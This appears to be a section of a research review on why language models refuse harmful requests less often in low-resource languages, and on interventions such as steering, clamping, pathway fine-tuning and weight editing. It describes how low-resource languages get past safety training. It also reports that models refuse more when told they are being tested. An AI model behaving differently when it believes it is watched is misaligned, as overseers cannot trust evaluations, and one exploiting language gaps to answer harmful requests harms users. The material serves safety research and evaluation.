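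Scarce data fits the overall pattern better. Aziz and colleagues grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the pages, 78.9% in those with 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less. They refused few harmless requests, about 10% even in the last group, so they weren't just refusing at random.

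But the amount of text doesn't predict the rate for each language. Swahili had the highest refusal rate of the six lowest-resource languages in Gemma and the second lowest in Qwen. Japanese has more than 1% of the web pages, but Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, compared with 76.6% in Hebrew, which has less text. Developers rarely publish how much text in each language they used for training, so a language's share of the web is only a rough guide to its share of the training data. Scarce text also often comes with poor tokenization, worse translations and little safety training, so their effects are hard to separate.

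### Script and tokenization

Script may help explain why Tajik does so badly. Tajik uses Cyrillic and Persian uses the Arabic script, so the two probably share few tokens, and a model may be unable to apply much of what it learned from Persian text to Tajik. Belarusian has an advantage here because its large relative, Russian, also uses Cyrillic.

Using a different script from English doesn't in itself make a model refuse less often. Llama answers only 3.8% of harmful requests in Russian and 6.1% in Arabic, but 82.9% in Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet.

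*Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models reply partly in the wrong language. Models, especially Llama models, did this more in languages such as Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Hindi than in French or Spanish. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to non-Latin scripts, but they include Vietnamese and Indonesian in the group, and both use the Latin alphabet. They didn't measure refusal, and Llama's low compliance rate in Arabic suggests that a tendency to mix languages doesn't always weaken it.

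Tokenization has a clearer effect in Amharic, which has its own script. Tokenizers break Amharic words into many small pieces, and models may have seen these pieces too rarely to process them well. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports that native speakers found severely corrupted script in Qwen2.5's Amharic replies, along with Chinese and Japanese words. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it probably wasn't distinguishing between them. The corrupted text also makes the 4.4% hard to interpret, because many of the replies that count as answers may have been useless.

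### Thin safety training in Japanese and Korean

Scarce text probably doesn't explain the high compliance rates in Japanese and Korean, particularly in Japanese. Indirect refusals might be part of the reason. Vij and colleagues note that refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Persian often avoid a direct "no" because it would be impolite. A classifier that reads a machine translation could mistake a soft refusal for an answer. But then French should have a high compliance rate too, and Llama's is only 2.3%.

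On prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, human raters found only about half of the replies in Japanese, Korean and Swahili acceptable for at least one of the two models. In Japanese, the automated judge disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of replies, the highest rate of the ten languages. Across all the languages, the most common disagreement was over replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge marked as acceptable. Such errors make a model look safer than it is, so they can't explain low refusal rates.

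More likely, the models learned Japanese and Korean from plenty of ordinary text but saw few refusals in those languages. Meta's list of officially supported languages for Llama 3.1 includes Thai and Hindi but not Japanese or Korean. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 71.3% of harmful requests in Thai and 67.0% in Hindi, compared with 57.0% in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean. Qwen2.5 7B refused more often in Japanese and Korean than in Hindi. Official support doesn't fully explain the differences, since Llama also refuses reliably in Dutch and Russian, which aren't on Meta's list. Testing the explanation directly would require the models' safety training data.

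A model that learns a language better doesn't necessarily become safer in it. Oppong and colleagues found that AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen for African languages, understood Hausa and Swahili relatively well but refused inconsistently, and often complied with harmful requests even in English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* reports a more encouraging result for Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages, which refused 82.4% of harmful requests in English and between 76.9% and 80.4% in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu.

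Gaps in safety training can also appear within English. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that refusal training carried over less well between tenses than between languages, and that adding examples in the missing tense to the training data fixed the problem. The likely cause is that the safety training didn't cover enough ways of phrasing a request. Scarce text and a missing grammatical category can't explain the failure, because English has more training text than any other language and an obligatory past tense. A model trained mainly on translated English requests could have similar gaps in Japanese or Korean.

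### Translated and localised requests

Mistranslation could explain some low refusal rates, so Aziz and colleagues also translated their requests back into English and scored their similarity to the originals, using a different measure from Wang and colleagues. The harmful requests scored 90.3 out of 100 in Thai and 92.4 in Swahili, but Qwen refused 81.5% of the Thai requests and only 22.9% of the Swahili ones. Khmer had the lowest score, 88.1, yet all three models refused more often in Khmer than in Amharic, which scored 92.1. Translation errors don't explain the differences between these languages well.

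A translation can be accurate and still sound unnatural or refer to unfamiliar things. Oppong and colleagues studied this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then rewrote each one with local references and more natural phrasing while keeping its harmful intent. The researchers compared both versions in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

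The average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal was almost the same for literal translations (1.05%) and localised ones (1.15%). The difference between harmful and harmless activations was also nearly the same for both, with cosine similarities from 0.95 to 0.996. Unnatural translation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for low refusal rates in these languages.

However, the refusal probability covers only a list of standard phrases, so it misses refusals that use other words or an unexpected language. A probability of about 1% therefore doesn't mean that the models answered 99% of the questions. For Swahili, the average was 0.2%, but Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili requests in their own test. The comparison between literal and localised questions is more reliable because the measure uses the same phrases for both.

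### Recognising harm and acting on it

If a model answers harmful requests because it doesn't distinguish them from harmless ones, it needs to learn the distinction. If it already makes the distinction but still doesn't refuse, a small adjustment might be enough.

Aziz and colleagues tested this with their direction from ten high-resource languages. They called a request's position along that direction its harmfulness score, and measured the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probability was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused.

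However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model tends to refuse when the score is above 5, and the average English score is 8 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones. If the averages in another language are 4 and 1, the two groups may still be easy to tell apart, but the model will answer most of the harmful requests. Adding the direction should then restore refusals, and in many cases it did, though low-resource languages needed stronger steering than high-resource ones.

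This is good evidence that the models have some information about harm, but it may overstate how well they recognise it. The harmless requests came from a general collection of everyday tasks, so they differ from the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. A model that detects only a word for "weapon" in a Khmer request might give the request a high score without identifying what the user wants.

Oppong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless activations in English, r, and in an African language, t, and measured how much of the English difference remained:

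retained share = (r · t) / (r · r)

For example, if r is (3, 4) and t is (2, −1), the retained share is (6 − 4) / 25, or 8%. At layer 16, the retained share was below 10% in almost every combination of model and language, and sometimes negative. Llama in Swahili was the exception, at about 27%.

Harmful and harmless requests can be easy to separate even when the retained share is small. Averages only one unit apart are enough if the requests within each group differ by much less than that. The negative values are harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues. The two teams used different prompts and layers, and Oppong and colleagues compared everything with English alone. Refusal directions can also look unrelated at one layer and similar at another, as Ivanova found for Bashkir, so measurements at layer 16 could miss a shared signal.

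*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* measures behaviour instead of activations, comparing how often models refuse when the prompt suggests ordinary use and when it explicitly indicates a test. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that models refused in English and Kannada, a language of southern India.

| Model | English, ordinary use | Kannada, ordinary use | English, explicit test | Kannada, explicit test |
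|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 63.8 | 91.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 | 65.8 | 84.4 | 88.4 |

In Qwen3-32B, the gap between English and Kannada refusal rates for harmful requests shrinks from 17.1 points to 2.6 when the model is told that it is being tested. In Qwen2.5-72B, the refusal rate becomes higher in Kannada than in English. Telling a model about a test can't improve its Kannada, so these models probably understood most of the requests they answered without the test cue and could have refused them. The cue might also make them refuse more harmless requests, which these figures don't cover.

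### Adding the direction only to harmful requests

Adding a refusal direction to every request would make a model refuse harmless ones too. Aziz and colleagues therefore used a classifier to decide when to add it, a method known as gated steering:

1. They computed a harm direction in each of the ten high-resource languages and found a ten-dimensional subspace that captured most of what these directions have in common.
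2. They trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests by their positions in this subspace, adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language to adjust it.
3. If the classifier labelled a new request harmful, they added the shared direction. If it labelled the request harmless, they ablated the direction.

They set the steering strength, λ, from the harmfulness scores in the high-resource languages:

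λ = (upper quartile of harmful scores) − (lower quartile of harmless scores)

The push is therefore roughly the distance from a low-scoring harmless request to a high-scoring harmful one. The table shows the average percentage of requests refused in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
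| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The method made all three models refuse many more harmful requests, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones except in Qwen. It barely changed their scores on a general knowledge test. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the benefit remained without examples from the target language. Without those examples, steering made Llama worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. Llama's harmfulness scores therefore seem to shift more between languages than Qwen's and Gemma's do.

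People checked 600 replies from these six languages and agreed with the automated judge 92.5% of the time. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had wrongly reported a refusal, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. However, these errors are too small to account for the improvement.

Gemma and Qwen still answered some harmful requests, mostly for different reasons. The classifier had wrongly labelled 93.7% of the requests in Gemma's failures harmless, so a better classifier could prevent most of them. In Qwen's failures, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the requests harmful, but the model answered even with the direction added. The clearest example is Amharic, where the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful requests but Qwen refused only 32.2%. Qwen may be unable to write a coherent refusal in Amharic, or its later layers may not respond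 to the direction as they do in other languages.

Aziz and colleagues conclude that refusal failures in low-resource languages are mostly failures to act. The large improvement in Gemma and Qwen supports this, but the classifier makes the decision that the model failed to make, using labelled examples and a threshold chosen for the target language. Its success shows that the information is available, not that the model had already identified the request as harmful.

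### From recognition to refusal in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan followed this process through the layers of Sarvam-30B, using a probe to identify the language of each prompt. The probe was right 99.6% of the time at the first layer, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at the last layer, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle layers therefore contain much less information about the language, and the harm directions for different languages are nearly parallel there. The model seems to recognise harm similarly in English and in Indian languages.

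The model recognises harm less strongly in the Indian languages than in English. At layer 11, the average harmful and harmless activations were 37.4 units apart in English and 22 to 25 units apart in the Indian languages. The harmful and harmless prompts were closely matched pairs, so a difference in topic is less likely to explain the separation than in the experiments by Aziz and colleagues. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap in refusals between languages is not caused by a failure to detect harm, but the lower harmfulness scores in low-resource languages suggest that the weaker signal may still contribute.

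The signal also has to reach the layers that produce the refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, at layer 10, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared by the last layer. They had to add it again for every new token to make the model refuse most of the harmful requests it had previously answered. A model that writes out its reasoning before replying may therefore need to maintain the signal throughout, and a weak signal could fade before the reply begins.

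Different parts of the model seem to produce refusals in different languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and each token uses only six of them. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at the last layer.

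Kompella and Mahajan suggest that refusal can fail in one language but not another because the model's last layers use different experts for different languages. However, these layers have to choose words in a particular language, so they would probably use different experts even if the model refused equally often in every language. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether the experts for refusal work less well in languages where the model refuses less often.

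The last layer's attention step also makes refusal less likely. Halving its output made Sarvam-30B refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only one of 35 harmless ones. The model could therefore refuse many of these requests without any new training. The change made the model only slightly worse at predicting text, but Kompella and Mahajan measured this on English Wikipedia articles, so its predictions could worsen more in Hindi or Tamil.

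## Carrying safety interventions from English to other languages

Models often have some information about harm even in languages where they rarely refuse, so several researchers have tried to make them act on it without collecting much safety data in each language. Gated steering adds a refusal direction only when a classifier flags a request. Other methods keep activation along the English refusal direction above a minimum, retrain a small part of the model, or edit its weights. All of these can reduce harmful answers, but so can making a model refuse everything or reply with nonsense. Evaluating a safety gain therefore also requires measuring wrongful refusals and lost ability.

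### Clamping the English direction in Nigerian languages

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested a method called clamping in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, and also in Swahili and Arabic. The refusal direction was the difference in means between 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, scaled to length 1. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation. Clamping sets a floor, α, and adds only enough to reach it:

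x′ = x + max(0, α − x · r̂) r̂

A floor of 8 raises an activation of 3 along the direction by 5 and leaves an activation of 9 unchanged. The intervention therefore adds nothing on requests that the model already represents as harmful.

But clamping can't widen the gap between harmful and harmless requests. If a harmful Hausa request lies at 5 along the refusal direction and a harmless one at 3, a floor of 8 moves both to 8, and the direction no longer distinguishes them. The model can then treat them differently only by using other information in the activations. The table shows the percentage of requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused before clamping and at the highest floor.

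| Language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 |
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The method works in Igala, where the model now refuses half of the harmful requests and few harmless ones. In Hausa, safety improves just as much, but the model refuses harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. Faruna writes in the summary that wrongful refusals in Qwen and Mistral 7B are below 8%, but at this setting that is true of Qwen only in Igala and Arabic.

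In Llama 3 8B, clamping made the model refuse at least 96% of harmless requests in every language. In Llama 3.1 70B, refusals of harmful requests rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in the four Nigerian languages, but Faruna didn't count refusals of harmless requests for this model, so it could have been refusing everything.

To fix the problem in Llama 3 8B, Faruna replaced the direction with that of a single sparse autoencoder feature. Refusals of harmful requests still rose by 53 points in Hausa, 62 in Igala and 70 in Igbo. Faruna didn't count wrongful refusals here either, but argued that they must be rare because steering changed the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts by less than 1 nat. However, the change was 1.35 nats in Igala and 2.35 in Igbo. A change below 1 nat also doesn't guarantee that wrongful refusals are rare, because Qwen refused half of the harmless Hausa requests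 after a change of only 0.49 nats.

Many of the refusals aren't about harm. Faruna read 128 replies and found that those from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models mostly expressed uncertainty about the language. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, 92% of the Yoruba replies flagged as refusals were genuine, as were 84% of the Igala ones.

Faruna concludes that clamping fails when a model initially refuses less than 15% or more than 60% of harmful requests in a language. The lower limit doesn't fit the results. Qwen's refusal rate in Igala rose from 2% to 51%, and the largest model gained 100 percentage points, which is possible only if it had refused nothing before. The upper limit is based on Arabic in Llama 3 8B, which started at 90% and had little room to improve.

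The distance between a language's activations and the English ones may be a better guide. Faruna measured this in Llama 3 8B as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average activations for harmful prompts in English and in the other language. With the single feature, refusals rose most in Igbo (distance 0.41), followed by Igala (0.55) and Hausa (0.60). In Arabic, Yoruba and Swahili, where the distance was at least 0.90, refusals rose by at most 20 points. This pattern could be a coincidence, since it comes from only six languages in one model.

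Arabic is the most puzzling case because clamping made Qwen refuse less. Faruna attributes this to a difference in geometry and warns against using the method in Arabic. But Wang and colleagues switched off Arabic refusals in a Qwen model of the same size by ablating the English direction. Before any intervention, that model refused about 84% of harmful Arabic requests, compared with 11% in Faruna's test. The two studies probably measured refusal differently. Faruna also generated replies with a strong penalty on repeated tokens, which could garble Arabic if the tokenizer splits words into short pieces that recur often.

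The effect on general ability is uncertain too. Mistral's score on MMLU, the knowledge exam, fell by 0.98 points, although Faruna's summary gives a maximum drop of 0.35. The MMLU test used a floor of 2, while Mistral's best safety results came from a floor of 25. MMLU is in English, so it doesn't measure whether the model got worse at answering questions in Igala.

### Training the pathways that languages share

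Clamping leaves the model's weights unchanged. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, instead trained the parts of a model that seem to produce refusals in both English and another language. They worked with English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Nepali, and found these parts in three steps:

1. For each language, they scored how much each neuron contributed to refusals of 802 harmful requests and to ordinary replies to 1,000 harmless ones. They kept neurons that ranked highly for the refusals and not for the ordinary replies.
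2. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first altered the second more than changing random neurons did. They call the linked neurons safety pathways.
3. They compared each language's pathways with the English ones and identified those that appeared in both.

To test whether the pathways matter, they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages on harmless requests. In Qwen3-8B, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 32.5% to 82.7%. When they did the same to an equal number of random pathways, the share was 32.7%. Random pathways are a rather weak comparison, though, because most neurons have little effect on any particular reply. A better comparison would use neurons that matter equally for ordinary replies.

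Disrupting only the shared pathways, which are a subset of the full pathways, raised the unsafe share even further, to 91.7%. A subset can't contain more of the safety mechanism than the full set, so the size of the increase doesn't reliably measure how much of that mechanism a set of neurons contains.

Miao and colleagues then trained only the pathway parameters, less than 1% of the model, using English as the reference. The table shows the percentage of Gemma 2 9B's answers to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, that were unsafe.

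| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 9.5 | 14.6 | 20.3 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.9 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| Shared safety neurons | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Safety pathways | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

Choosing which parameters to train clearly helped, since ordinary fine-tuning made little difference in most languages and made results slightly worse in Bengali. It is less clear that the links between neurons matter, because an earlier method that trains shared neurons but ignores these links did equally well in Bengali and slightly better in Chinese.

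Miao and colleagues report that the model largely kept its general abilities. But the unsafe-answer rate covers only harmful requests, so a model could also lower it by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards a model for representing different languages along the same direction. *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues) instead adjusts the attention heads most responsible for harmful content in each language separately. This approach might suit languages whose safety mechanisms overlap little with the English ones.

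### Editing weights instead of activations

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, calculate a single change to the weights instead of training the model through many small updates. They first tried strengthening the neurons that respond to harm in English, which made the model safer in several other languages, but by very different amounts. The neurons that respond to harm in low-resource languages overlapped less with the English ones, so strengthening the English set may miss much of what the model uses in those languages.

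They therefore edited the weights so that a harmful request in, say, Bengali would activate the safety neurons as its English version does. Let X be the inputs to these neurons for harmful requests in the other language, W the current weights and Y the English activations to match. The gap to close is D = Y − XW. With H as the inputs for harmless requests, the edit ΔW is the one that minimises

‖X ΔW − D‖² + γ‖H ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

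The first term closes the gap, the second keeps harmless requests unchanged, and the third keeps the edit small. The coefficients γ and λ weight the last two terms. A further constraint limits the edit to a few directions, which makes it less likely to overfit the examples. The best edit has an exact formula, so it can be computed without iterative training.

For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with a weight of 1. A harmful Bengali request has inputs (1, 2), so the neuron's value is 3, while its value for the English version is 7. A harmless request has inputs (1, 0) and a value of 1. Raising the second weight to 3 gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 for the harmful Bengali request, which matches the English version, and leaves the harmless one at 1. If the harmless request's inputs were also close to (1, 2), no edit could raise one value without raising the other. The method depends on the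 model already separating the two kinds of request.

Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 harmful requests, machine-translated from English. The table shows how many received unsafe answers.

| Language | Llama 3.2 3B, before | Llama 3.2 3B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Chinese | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Vietnamese | 10 | 2 | 21 | 6 |
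| Japanese | 79 | 34 | 39 | 9 |
| Bengali | 110 | 65 | 98 | 60 |
| Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 48 | 24 |

The edit is least effective in the languages that most need it. In Qwen, it removed more than three-quarters of the unsafe answers in Japanese but only 39% in Bengali. In Hebrew, unsafe answers rose slightly in both the 3B and 1B versions of Llama 3.2, from 109 to 115 in the 1B version. Increases this small could be due to chance, but the edit didn't help Hebrew in either Llama model. It did help in Qwen, so Hebrew grammar can't explain the difference between the models.

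MPO is a training method meant to make models as safe in other languages as they are in English. In Qwen2.5 7B, it did better than the edit, with 25 unsafe answers in Bengali compared with the edit's 60. The edit did better overall in Llama 3.2 3B. Combining the two usually worked best, and Qwen then gave 11 unsafe answers in Bengali.

The loss of accuracy is small in most models but not all. Accuracy on multilingual maths problems fell from 32.0% to 31.6% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.5% to 25.1% in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Accuracy on multilingual knowledge questions fell from 47.2% to 44.9% in Qwen2.5 3B.

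The choice of examples for the calculation also matters. When Liang and colleagues left out one of the two sets of examples, Llama 3.2 1B stayed about as safe, but its maths accuracy fell from 18.4% to 11.0%. Leaving out the other set reduced maths accuracy to 0.1% and made the model much less safe. Maths and knowledge tests contain few questions that sound dangerous, so good scores don't rule out an increase in refusals of harmless requests.

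### When changing safety features changes the language

A safety intervention can also damage the language of the reply. Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied this risk in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. They found the features that predict harmful or harmless replies and the five sparse autoencoder features that best identify each language, then measured how similar the two groups' directions are.

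For each feature a in the first group A, they found the most similar feature b in the second group B, then averaged these best matches:

S(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σₐ max_b cos(a, b)

Suppose A has two safety features and B has two language features. The first safety feature has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the language features, and the second has 0.2 and 0.3. The score is the average of their best matches, 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6. The score can be high even when no feature is in both groups, because different features can have similar directions. In the late layers of Qwen, the Hindi harm features and language features had little direct overlap (0.09) but a similarity of 0.57. Removing the harm features from those layers would also remove part of what marks the text as Hindi.

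In the Vietnamese-Chinese test, Upadhyaya and Sikdar gave the models Vietnamese requests and intervened at layer 19 for the first 100 tokens of each reply. They ablated the Vietnamese features that predict harmless replies and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. A language detector then identified the language of each line of the reply, and judge models rated its fluency.

| Model | Similarity of Vietnamese and Chinese features | Fall in the share of lines in Vietnamese | Highly fluent replies (%) | Harmful replies, before and after (%) |
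|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.028 | 0.004 | 98 | 26.5, 20.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.223 | 0.051 | 90 | 9.7, 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.809 | 0.613 | 64 | 19.6, 15.6 |

Llama kept writing in Vietnamese after the intervention, while Qwen mostly stopped. The loss of Vietnamese was greater in models whose safety and language features were more similar, but three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six. A control within Qwen is better evidence. When the researchers chose safety features nearly perpendicular to the language features, the share of Vietnamese changed by only about 0.01. Harmful replies fell from 19.6% to 17.2%, a smaller safety gain than without this restriction.

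The safety gain is odd because ablating features for harmless replies and inserting features for harmful ones should have made the models less safe, if the features do what their labels suggest. Part of the reason may be that the judge was told to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. This could explain some of the improvement in Qwen, but it could hardly explain the improvement in Llama, where 98% of the replies were highly fluent.

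The same rule affects an experiment in Hindi, where ablating five harm features reduced harmful replies in Llama from 27.2% to 8.2%. Only 76% of the replies were highly fluent afterwards, so some may have counted as safe because they were broken. A German experiment is more convincing because 92% of the replies were highly fluent. It reduced harmful replies in Llama from 28.3% to 16.2% by strengthening features for harmless replies at a layer where those features had little in common with the language features.

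Testing an intervention only in English can miss how much it degrades output in other languages. On MultiJail, ablating each language's harm features in Llama reduced harmful replies by about 7 percentage points in English, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. But the share of text in the right language fell by 4 percentage points in English, 11 in Arabic, 20 in Vietnamese and 23 in Chinese. After the ablation, 93% of replies in English were highly fluent, compared with about 80% in Vietnamese and Chinese, though some replies may have been clumsy even without the intervention.

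### Isolated English features and successful English directions

English refusal directions work in many languages, but Upadhyaya and Sikdar question whether transfer from English has a sound geometric basis, because English safety features are the least similar to those of other languages. Layer depth may partly explain why transfer still works. In Llama and Gemma, safety features were most similar across languages in the middle layers, while English differed most clearly near the output. Wang and colleagues took Llama's English direction from around layer 12 of 32, well before the layers where the model selects particular words.

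English may also look isolated because Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their autoencoders for Llama and Qwen largely on the Pile, a mostly English dataset. As in the study by Brinkmann and colleagues, other languages could seem to share features only because the autoencoders don't distinguish them well. *Multilingual Steering by Design* trained matching English-only and multilingual autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which could be used to check this. If English stopped standing out with the multilingual autoencoders, the training text would be the likely cause of its apparent isolation.

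Isolation could also make English a better source. In the late layers of Qwen, English safety features overlapped less with language features than the safety features of any other language did. A direction that carries little information about language should be less likely to switch a Vietnamese reply into another language. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes English as a default in the two models it studied, because they returned to English when the direction for another language was removed. A model may need few features to mark its default language.

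The same paper found that steering Llama's Spanish refusal towards English changed the language, but the model still refused. Changing the language can therefore leave safety intact, even though changing safety features sometimes disrupts the language. This doesn't show that safety training in English carries over to Spanish, since the model was already refusing in Spanish.

### What a sound test in a new language needs

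To test whether an English refusal direction works in Hausa, a researcher first needs a probe that can distinguish harmful Hausa requests from harmless ones on similar topics, in examples it wasn't trained on. If the probe fails, steering may still work, but if steering also fails, the failure is much harder to interpret.

Next, the researcher should compare the English direction with several random directions, tuned in the same way, at a range of strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) learned a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. That vector was trained to do this, so ordinary refusal directions may behave more simply, but a result at one strength can't establish what a vector does in general. The researcher should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another.

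The researcher also needs to compute a direction from Hausa for comparison. If the model rarely refuses in Hausa, this direction may be mostly noise, as the Bashkir one may have been. The researcher can check this by splitting the prompts in half and computing a direction from each half. If the two directions are far from parallel, the researcher needs more or better prompts before concluding that English and Hausa differ.

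Native speakers should write at least some of the harmful and harmless requests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses in ten languages. Overall translation quality had little to do with which prompts were unusually unsafe in a particular language, but severe mistranslations produced many of the most extreme cases. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and found that the language families that seemed least safe also tended to have the worst translations. Differences between models remained after adjusting for translation quality.

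Even good translations can miss what counts as harmful locally. *BabelSafe* (2026) therefore builds its test from 17 regional sources of AI regulation in 13 language settings, which include Turkish and Korean but not Hausa. Its 51,000 examples would be hard to match in a small language, but a few hundred prompts written by native speakers, used alongside translated ones, would be enough to show whether the two sets give very different results.

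The replies need at least three labels: refusal, harmful answer and useless answer. If useless answers count as safe, an intervention can score well by breaking the model. A similar problem arises if "I'm not sure what language this is" counts as a refusal. The researcher should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests, including ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

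Fluency and the choice of language need separate scores, because an intervention can preserve one and ruin the other. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language a model writes in, combines scores for language control and relevance using the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b). A method that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets 0.18, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary average. Neither score measures grammar. To measure it, native speakers could count errors in agreement or politeness with and without steering, or researchers could test whether the steered model still prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

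When a study tests several languages, steering strengths and measures, some comparisons will look good by chance. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a test of multilingual refusal, limited this risk by choosing six main comparisons after a pilot study and before the rest of the data was collected, and by correcting for all 46 tests. Two judge models labelled every response, and neither came from a company whose models were under test. A study of Hausa could do the same with little extra work. It could also translate each request into English as a simple baseline that steering should beat.
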